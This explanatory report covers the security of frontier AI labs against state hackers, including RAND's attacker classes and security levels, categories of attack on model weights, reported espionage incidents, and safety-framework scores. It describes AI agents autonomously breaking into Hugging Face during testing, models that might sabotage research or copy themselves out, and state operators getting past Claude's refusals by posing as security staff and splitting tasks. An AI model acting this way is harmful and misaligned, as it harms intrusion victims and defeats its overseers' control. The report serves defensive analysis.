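# Securing AI systems against state hackers, and who answers when an AI system hacks

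## What is being protected, from whom, and what does “AI hacking” mean?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, are not sufficiently protected against hackers working for China and other states, according to a December 2026 report covered in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Hindustan Times, 2026). In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). An agent is a model that pursues a goal by taking many actions with software tools, without a human approving each step.

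People use “AI hacking” to mean both attacks *on* AI systems and attacks *by* them. An attack on an AI system is a break-in at the company that built it or runs it, usually to copy the model or tamper with it. In an attack by an AI system, a model does the breaking in, and it matters whether a human picked the target. In late 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated its model Claude and used it against more than 30 organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* reports that AI agents carried out up to 90% of that attack autonomously, but it was still a human operation that used AI as a tool. In the Hugging Face case, no human had told the agents to attack that victim, which makes it an *autonomous intrusion*.

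Human-directed AI hacking is no longer rare. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that state-associated groups use AI tools to assist their cyber operations. The evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses, so it covers only what those companies noticed and chose to publish.

Attacks on AI systems and attacks by them involve the same companies, and often the same machines. Labs test their agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to stop anything inside it from reaching anything outside. An agent that gets out of a sandbox on the company's own network is already past the outer defences that a foreign spy would have to defeat. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for keeping out the most capable states, therefore treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy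 itself to outside computers as an insider threat. They expect the defences against such a model to overlap substantially with those against a state, although their first draft contains no measures specific to such models.

Some of the people who set priorities in this field also take the two together. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important task of all, and they placed the study of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure among the ten most cost-effective. (Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs, and the paper discloses that Irregular may profit if people follow its advice.)

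The most worrying connection is that a thief can use a stolen model to hack. The hackers who misused Claude had to work through Anthropic's service, where Anthropic could monitor them and cut them off. It could not have done either if they had been running a private copy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) lists the difficulty of assembling enough experts as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects. A stolen model that does expert work would ease that shortage.

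### Weights, and the pipeline around them

An AI model's abilities, such as translating a letter or finding a flaw in a program, depend on its *weights*, a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. For a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), the file runs to terabytes, which is hard to smuggle out over a monitored network but fits on hard drives that a person could carry.

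*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research institute RAND, supplied much of the vocabulary that security specialists now use for this problem. It concentrates on the weights because they embody everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the research. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only two further things: the architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, on average about three quarters of one). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than ten trillion words. These figures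 are for models of 2023, but they give an idea of how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one.

A company cannot take back a stolen copy of its model's weights. It can disable a stolen password by changing it, but stolen weights keep working without any connection to the company. The original file stays where it was, so the company may not notice the theft. Every copy can also be copied again, on machines in countries where no court order will reach them. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model that leaked in 2023 and a model whose leak the French company Mistral confirmed in 2024.

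The safeguards also can't be relied on once someone else has the weights. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the company can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but these safeguards run on its own servers. Others are in the weights, because the company has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Whoever has the weights can wear these refusals away by training the model further on examples in which it complies, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Companies also reduce safeguards themselves when they have reason to. OpenAI said it had intentionally reduced those of the models in the July test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A thief would have the same control without the company's reasons for restraint.

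Around the weights lies the *deployment pipeline*: the software, accounts, suppliers and machines through which a company builds, tests, delivers and runs a model. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection, and they give a fair picture of how far the pipeline stretches:

- the training run;
- the research environment, where staff modify and study large trained models;
- internal use by the company's own employees;
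- the public service that customers reach over the internet;
- copies that run on another organisation's premises.

An intruder can start at any of these and work towards the weights. Intruders often get in with *credentials*, the passwords, keys and other secrets that a computer accepts as proof of who someone is. An attacker with an engineer's credentials looks like the engineer to the computer. Another way in is a *zero-day*, a software flaw that the people who could fix it don't yet know about, and so have had zero days to fix. Updating software doesn't help against a zero-day because there is no update to install.

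Theft is also only part of the problem. RAND's 2024 study was deliberately limited to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, whereas Thiergart and colleagues aimed to protect the secrecy, integrity and availability of a lab's critical assets. A saboteur can corrupt a model's training data without having to smuggle terabytes out of the lab. An attacker can also reproduce a model's abilities without its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique called *distillation*.

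The methods behind a model are also valuable, and they are harder to protect than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Someone may be able to pass on a technique worth months of progress in a short conversation, whereas stealing weights requires copying a file.

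### Five classes of attacker

No company can afford to defend against everyone, so each has to decide whom to defend against. AI companies used to think mainly of criminals and competitors. Now big technology companies are targets “in the same way” as countries, according to the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

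RAND sorts attackers into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
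| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | A criminal syndicate, or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | A leading cyber power on one of its few top-priority operations |

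The employee in the third row has far less money and skill than the syndicate but already has access to the building. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment.

Because the classes describe operations rather than actors, the same state can appear in two rows. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for the few operations that matter most to them. A system at one of the five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, should stop operations of the class with the same number. The December findings use this scale. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand account of *Financial Times* reporting.

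An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, but its other advantages probably matter more. It starts from access that the state has built up over decades, including in other people's networks, and from techniques that outside experts may not know exist. It can combine hackers with human spies and physical break-ins, and tailor all of them to one target. The state has already paid for much of this. Security teams often estimate what an attack would cost (RAND's example is $500,000 for a way into the Chrome browser), but a state with a stock of reusable tools pays much less for one more operation. Of the 38 attack methods RAND examined, eight were likely out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered them.

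It is hard for anyone outside government to judge how good these operations are. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known incidents will underestimate the threat. RAND's account of the top two classes, OC4 and OC5, instead rests on the informed judgement of the 32 experts it interviewed, who agreed much less about these classes than about the lower ones.

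The scale also measures attackers in people, months and dollars, and AI agents may make those measures less reliable. If a small group can have agents do the work of a hundred specialists, its headcount is a poor measure of what it can do. It would still lack a state's spies, legal cover and decades of access.

### How the law grades states of mind

A state that steals a model does so intentionally, but when an AI agent breaks into a system unasked, the people behind it may not have intended a break-in. The law's response depends heavily on their state of mind. Lawyers distinguish several mental states, ranked from most to least blameworthy.

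Suppose a man keeps a dog, his neighbour keeps hens, and one afternoon the dog gets into the neighbour's garden and kills them.

If the man opened the gate because he wanted the dog to kill the hens, he acted with *intention*. If he opened it to let a delivery van in, practically certain that the dog would kill the hens, he acted with *knowledge*, even though killing them was not his aim. If he knew that the latch was loose and that the dog had got out before, and left for the day anyway, that is *recklessness*, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk. If he never thought about the latch, though any careful owner would have checked it, that is *negligence*.

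On the bottom rung, *strict liability*, the man's state of mind doesn't matter. He has to pay for the hens even if the latch was new, he had checked it that morning, and a falling tree broke the fence. English law has a very similar rule for dogs that kill livestock, including poultry. The usual reason for such rules is that whoever keeps a source of danger should bear its costs, even if they did nothing wrong.

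The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which many US states drew on for their criminal statutes, uses the top four rungs but calls intention "purpose". Serious crimes usually require purpose, knowledge or recklessness. A lawsuit for compensation can often succeed on negligence, and in some areas on strict liability. So for the same dead hens, the owner may get a criminal record, have to pay compensation, or face neither, depending on what the neighbour or a prosecutor can prove about him.

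All of this concerns how blameworthy the owner is. The dog's wishes don't matter, but its past behaviour helps to show what the owner knew or should have known. For an AI agent, the corresponding evidence would be earlier escapes, warnings from staff and test results. The comparison makes the company look somewhat better than it should, because the owner of a pet that slips out had not given it a task. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities with safeguards turned down, which is closer to training a dog to hunt and letting it loose in a fenced yard. That dog's owner could be reckless, merely negligent or blameless, depending on what he knew about the fence.

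## How could a state steal or sabotage an AI model, and what has been tried?

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 *attack vectors*, ways to get closer to a model's weights and copy them. The researchers took candidates from published work on computer security and from interviews with experts. They listed a method if they found evidence that it had worked against real computer systems, if more than one expert testified to real cases that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, as with several of the methods specific to AI. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 somewhere, though not necessarily against an AI lab.

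The list has nine categories:

| Category | Methods | In general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using software flaws, from ones with an available update to a stockpile of zero-days |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff out of passwords, guessing them or finding exposed ones |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the system that checks credentials, sometimes through a deliberate backdoor |
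| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the data or a badly configured way in |
| AI-specific methods | 5 | Using flaws in machine-learning software, or copying a model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that equipment gives off, and reaching machines with no network connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to an armed break-in or a military takeover |
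| Supply chain | 3 | Going through the company's equipment, borrowed code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, or getting a spy hired |

More than a third of the methods involve people, buildings or suppliers. Suppliers matter because a company builds very little of what it runs on. According to the summary of *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the lead author of RAND's report, the owner of a computer system has never heard of around 98% of its components.

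### How feasible the attacks are

RAND scored each method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each of its five classes of attacker, based on its estimate of how likely a single operation by that class is to succeed. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the security that nearly every company has, so a high score doesn't mean the method would work at a well-defended lab.

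A low score can mislead too, because a state can try more than once. If one operation had a 20% chance of success and a state mounted ten, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 89%. (This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is generous to the attacker if the lab learns from the failures.)

RAND treated any score above 1 as feasible, and by that measure only OC4 and OC5 attackers could use eight of the methods. Far weaker attackers can use many of the others. RAND's example is a $180 USB cable that can give an outsider full remote control of a computer.

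The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and are more reliable for some categories than for others. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital break-ins. They disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers, human spies and unusual access to networks, where states have the largest advantage. Opinions varied especially on reading a computer's activity from the signals it leaks and on having a large supply of zero-days. On the AI-specific methods, the experts agreed only that nobody knew how feasible they were. They did agree that insiders are a serious risk.

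All of this assumes that the attacker is a foreign state trying to stay hidden. A lab would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its domestic powers to get them.

### Stealing, tampering and disrupting

RAND's list covers only theft. A state might instead tamper with a model, or disrupt the data centres that train and run it.

A state that steals the weights of a rival's model gains the model's abilities and a private copy to test attacks on. Its researchers can search the copy for prompts that make the model misbehave, then try them on the original, which the rival's companies and ministries may depend on. A state with few advanced chips to run the model on would gain less from the theft.

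A saboteur might alter training data or code inside the lab so that the finished model writes insecure software for certain customers, or performs a little worse than it should. Until someone noticed, the state would have leverage over everyone who relied on the model. The result is less certain than with theft, because the saboteur has to predict how the change will affect the trained model. Attackers have had this kind of access before. RAND cites a 2010 report that hackers who broke into Google had been able to alter its source code.

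Disrupting a data centre, for instance through its power or cooling, gains the attacker time but not a model. That time may be very valuable to a state that is behind and expects to catch up. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010 and had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme while the operators' screens showed normal readings. An outage is more obvious than a theft, even if its cause is unclear, and it invites retaliation. Sabotage might still appeal to a state that couldn't run a stolen model.

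### The public record of attempts

The evidence for actual attempts varies a lot in quality. A court verdict or an admission by the victim is close to proof. A criminal charge or a government's attribution is an official allegation. Press reports based on unnamed sources are weaker still, though they may well be right.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and stole details of the company's technology. Cade Metz reported this in *The New York Times* in July 2024, citing anonymous sources. They said the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

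Two intrusions at Microsoft followed. In mid-2023, hackers whom Microsoft and the US government link to China read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders. Two months later, it said the group had also accessed some of its source code. Microsoft has confirmed both intrusions, but the identity of the hackers remains an official allegation. Neither intrusion is known to have involved an AI model, but both are relevant because Microsoft was running OpenAI's models on its cloud at the time and spends far more on security than a young AI company can.

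The strongest case is against an insider, Google software engineer Linwei Ding. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while involved with technology companies in China. Under US law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it. The government doesn't have to have asked for the theft, so the verdict doesn't prove that China directed him. The files would help someone build the machines for training a model, but they weren't model weights.

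Criminals have also tried to get access to unreleased models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group, apparently after money, that stole access keys from an AI vendor's test environment and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and according to Anthropic all of them failed. Only Anthropic's own account supports this, and the company has an obvious interest in reporting that the attempts failed, so that claim is harder to believe than the claim that the group wanted the model.

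Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a “sophisticated recording device” in one of its San Francisco offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with secretly installing it, as SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports, and the company dismissed him. The allegation leaves open who, if anyone, was meant to receive the recordings. In DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026), researchers said that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

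A recorder in a meeting room could be very good at collecting research ideas, though it can't copy terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the 2024 framework to cover the theft of research know-how and identified 44 attack vectors.

Nvidia makes the processors used to train many leading AI models. In November 2026, PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026) reported that Huang had admitted to the board an affair with a business executive. According to *The New York Times*, US intelligence had determined that the executive was gathering information for Beijing. PBS News' *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026) reports China's denial. By 17 November Huang no longer ran the company; Digital Journal's *AI and spies* (2026) calls him Nvidia's former boss. The spying claim rests on a newspaper's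 account of intelligence findings. It concerns a supplier to AI labs and does not involve the theft of a model.

AI labs have been hiring people who used to work in counterintelligence. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI's comparable hiring rose from nine to 22 in a year, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese article that cites the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. In early 2024 OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. It recently advertised for a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of up to $500,000.

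Constantin, summarising a *Financial Times* report based partly on unnamed sources, adds that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Anthropic states in a filing with the US securities regulator that people using false identities have already tried to get jobs at the company, and that it expects more attempts. The filing is firmer evidence than the news report because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors, but it doesn't establish who was behind the attempts.

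US military investigators say they are helping companies defend against foreign spies, but some executives say the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*).

None of these cases is a publicly confirmed theft of a leading lab's *closed* weights, meaning weights the company keeps to itself. The closest are the leaks of Meta's weights in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Meta's weights leaked while it was sharing them with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither company accused a state.

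That is only somewhat reassuring. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. On the other hand, the hiring shows only that the labs are worried about theft, not that it has happened.

### State hackers with AI tools

There is much better evidence that state hackers use AI models to break into other organisations than that they steal or sabotage the models themselves, because AI companies can see what customers do with their models. The fullest account of a single campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a Chinese operation the company detected in mid-September 2025.

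The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A human operator specified each target. Copies of Claude then explored the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. A person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen credentials and made the final decision on what data to take. The operators got round Claude's training against such work by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

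Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four to six, the success rate was between 13% and 20%. That is low for a campaign known for its automation, although a spy service may think breaching even one government agency is worth the effort. Claude sometimes invented findings or reported credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the “tactical” work drew the most criticism. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described the operation as advanced automation under human direction and thought existing tools could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but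 probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, called the attacks trivial but was worried by how far the AI had coordinated them. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* mentions a suspicion that the announcement was marketing.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Anthropic based its estimate on the number and speed of requests, but it did not define a unit of tactical work. In its two worked examples, Claude worked for between one and six hours and the human for between two and 20 minutes, so the human share of the time was about 3 to 5%. But people made nearly all the decisions that determined who got hacked and what was stolen. Both measures can be accurate, and the critics' point that people were in charge holds under either.

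Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its main state-linked case is a Russian group that targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group was especially interested in military drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

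Its automation went further than that of the 2025 campaign in at least one respect. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malicious software and, if so, kept rewriting it until it went undetected. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forces attackers to build new ones. Rebuilding takes attackers much less effort if agents can do it. A human still chose each target.

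Anthropic gives no success rate for the Russian group. It reports that one part of the operation took mail from at least eight organisations, but those may not all be among the 20 or so targets, so dividing one number by the other would be misleading. Anthropic also reports that a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives), working without a state, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, or at least a third.

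A second group, based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic does not call it state-sponsored. The group's automated collection of foreign military and government material matched the priorities of a state intelligence service, but two of its members were undergraduates, and it concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though some may not be real, since Claude had often overstated its findings the year before.

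The 2026 report is easier to check than the 2025 one. Unlike the earlier report, it includes technical traces that other security teams can look for in their own records, and Microsoft had independently described the Russian group's attacks on hotel guests in July 2026. Who the hackers worked for is less certain. Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, and Reuters uses the word “suspected” in a story carried by ThePrint, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Attribution may also get harder in general. Investigators used to treat a very skilled operation as a sign of a state, but Anthropic thinks AI has made that sign unreliable.

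The cases are also a skewed sample. Anthropic picked the notable ones, and a careful intelligence service has good reason to run a downloaded model on its own machines rather than use an American company's monitored product.

The state-linked cases are legally simple because people chose the victims and wanted the break-ins, so the intention is clear no matter how much of the hacking the AI did. The Changsha group's reconnaissance system comes closest to an exception. Its operators told it which sectors to search, but after each round it added new targets based on what it had found.

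## How well are the leading AI companies protected?

No theft of closed weights has been confirmed. That may be because the labs' defences work, because states haven't tried very hard, or because a theft has gone unnoticed. Which explanation is most likely depends partly on how good the defences are, which security specialists usually describe using RAND's five security levels.

### The five security levels

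Each level matches one of RAND's five classes of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also does what SL1 and SL2 require. RAND gave examples of suitable measures for each level, roughly as follows.

SL1 should stop amateurs. It requires the basics that most technology companies already have, such as prompt software updates, a second login step after the password and a filter for malicious email.

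SL2 should stop a professional hacker who is looking for easy targets. It mostly requires applying standard corporate security thoroughly. A lab at this level encrypts stored weights, controls who can reach them, watches its network for intruders and hires outsiders to look for security weaknesses.

SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so the lab has to assume that an employee may be working against it. It keeps fewer copies of the weights, stores them on a small number of closely watched systems, and gives fewer people access to them. Employees who only need to use the model get an interface that returns answers but makes it hard to copy the weights. Skilled outside teams test the lab's defenses with realistic attacks.

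SL4 should stop a standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency. Such an attacker may well have zero-days, so the lab can't rely on any single product being free of flaws. It adds independent layers of defence, such as hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running, and it checks its suppliers, equipment and buildings much more closely.

SL5 is meant to stop a leading cyber power's top-priority operations. Its measures include networks with no outside connection, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and purpose-built hardware that runs a model without ever releasing its weights. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible and that labs would probably need government help to reach it. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues try to specify what SL5 would require.

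### Why a level is a judgement

The most direct test of whether a lab has reached SL4 would be to have a hundred professionals attack it for a year. A large lab could afford the $10 million that RAND allows for such an operation, but a hired team would lack an intelligence agency's decades of access to other people's networks and couldn't legally blackmail anyone. Assessors instead compare the lab's defences with a list of measures and estimate which attacks would succeed. Even RAND's experts disagreed about the top two classes of attacker, so two careful assessors could put the same lab at different levels.

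A single level also hides differences within a company. A lab might guard its training machines well and a contractor's platform badly, and a thief will look for the weakest route to the weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the December rating applies to the labs, while the warning about state hackers concerns their AI systems.

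The levels are about the theft of weights, so they don't show how well a lab protects its research or whether anyone could tamper with its models. That gap became more worrying in December 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites US officials who say that OpenAI and Anthropic each have software that can break some of the encryption protecting banks and state secrets. Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called recent undisclosed discoveries by AI companies a “significant threat” to cryptographic systems. The NSA also says that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A spy who wanted such a discovery might need to take only a short program or a mathematical argument, and limits designed to stop terabytes of weights from leaving would do little to prevent that.

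Critics often object that scales like this one reward written policy over real resistance. RAND defines a level by the attackers it should stop, but checking that a company has an insider-threat programme is much easier than checking that the programme would catch a spy. A company might therefore improve its grade mainly with paperwork.

Two incidents in 2026 support the objection to some extent. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). Although Claude helped them, the three researchers were closer to RAND's weaker attackers than to an intelligence agency. The effort was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). The break-in shows that an actual attack can find weaknesses that a review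 of policies might miss. It doesn't show that OpenAI is below SL3, because getting into ChatGPT isn't the same as getting to the weights.

The other incident involved *data-labelling vendors*, firms whose workers annotate data for AI companies. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took weights or reached customer data. That was a fast response, but the route had been open for several weeks and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, so the response time doesn't show that its detection was good.

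### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Accounts of the story differ slightly. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, writes “at or slightly below” (translated from Greek). Mehta's article has “at or below”, but its summary puts both companies below SL3. The difference matters because a lab below SL3 can't count on stopping well-organised criminals either.

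Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council, has looked into how both companies protect themselves. She said they are “not even fully” at SL3, which she considers well short of what it takes to stop a state like China.

A lab at SL3 should be able to keep out ten experienced criminals working for several months. It can't reliably keep out an intelligence agency running a standard operation, and RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 of those a year. China would therefore have a realistic chance of breaking into OpenAI or Anthropic without making either company one of its few top priorities. Any given attempt could still fail, since a lab that falls short of SL4 can stop some state operations.

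Stealing the weights of a model that is already on sale could also give the thief a restricted model. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, but the generally available Claude Fable 5 has identical weights, with more filters around it.

Anthropic disputed the account of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal. The objection is fair, because outsiders can overlook defences that a company doesn't advertise. They can also overlook weaknesses, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain but doesn't show that it is too low. Faisal reports no rebuttal from OpenAI. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

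Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and said that no frontier developer meets that bar. It put sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several new zero-days in one attack, “out of scope” for its current safeguards. Excluding those states is consistent with a rating below SL4. Anthropic also may not fully meet RAND's SL3, which should stop insiders as well as syndicates, but that depends on what “sophisticated” means. RAND's example of an insider is a disgruntled employee, and Anthropic may have had someone more capable in mind.

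The rating also agrees with an earlier outside estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which put the security of frontier AI companies at broadly SL3. That paper also described an April 2026 breach in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, which may be the same incident that The Next Web describes. In April 2025, the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* had given its fictional leading lab only SL2. If both estimates were right, the leading labs have improved by about one level in a year and a half, while their models have become far more worth stealing. But both estimates were made largely from outside, and assessors who read the same public material will tend to agree even when it is misleading.

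Reaching a higher level would slow the companies down as well as cost them money. Mehta reports that Rosen told the *Financial Times* they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can reach, all of which could slow research. A researcher who has to move to an isolated machine for every experiment will run fewer experiments. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the labs. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the labs could do a lot more and should be required to.

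### What the companies have promised

Most leading AI companies have published a *safety framework*, a policy for handling catastrophic risks from their models. Many did so after promising to at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. In these frameworks, companies usually say they will apply stronger safeguards, including stronger security, once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of these promises. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks and governing the whole process. A framework gets 0% for a criterion it never mentions, 25% for one it partially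 addresses and 100% for one it meets to the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as “may consider”.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%. OpenAI got 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best-scoring passages from all twelve would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the frameworks were measured against practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop.

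On security, Stelling and colleagues looked separately at the standard a company sets for itself and at the measures it promises to take. Some companies did well on one and badly on the other:

- Google DeepMind got 75% for its standard. It was the clearest of the five, because it ties RAND's security levels to specific model abilities and gives reasons. For example, it recommends substantially stronger security for models that could help a thief build still more powerful ones.
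- Meta also got 75% for its standard, which for the most dangerous models limits access to a small number of experts. It got only 10% for its measures.
- OpenAI got 10% for its standard, the lowest score, because it declined to state what would count as sufficient security. It got 40% for its measures, which it described in detail for models of “High” capability but not for the more dangerous “Critical” ones.
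- Anthropic also got 40% for its measures. It gave details for its second safety tier but only broad goals for the third, and it had not defined a security standard for the fourth.
- xAI got 0% for its measures. It stated that it had “implemented appropriate information security standards” and did not say which.

Amazon scored highest on measures, with 74%, for nearly three pages that name specific encryption standards. The Emirati company G42 scored highest on its standard, with 90%, but the study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

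Hardly any company showed that its measures would meet its own standard. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on this, and Amazon scored highest, at 50%, for using mathematical methods to verify some of its protections. Readers of most frameworks can therefore learn roughly what the company intends to do, but not why it thinks that would be enough.

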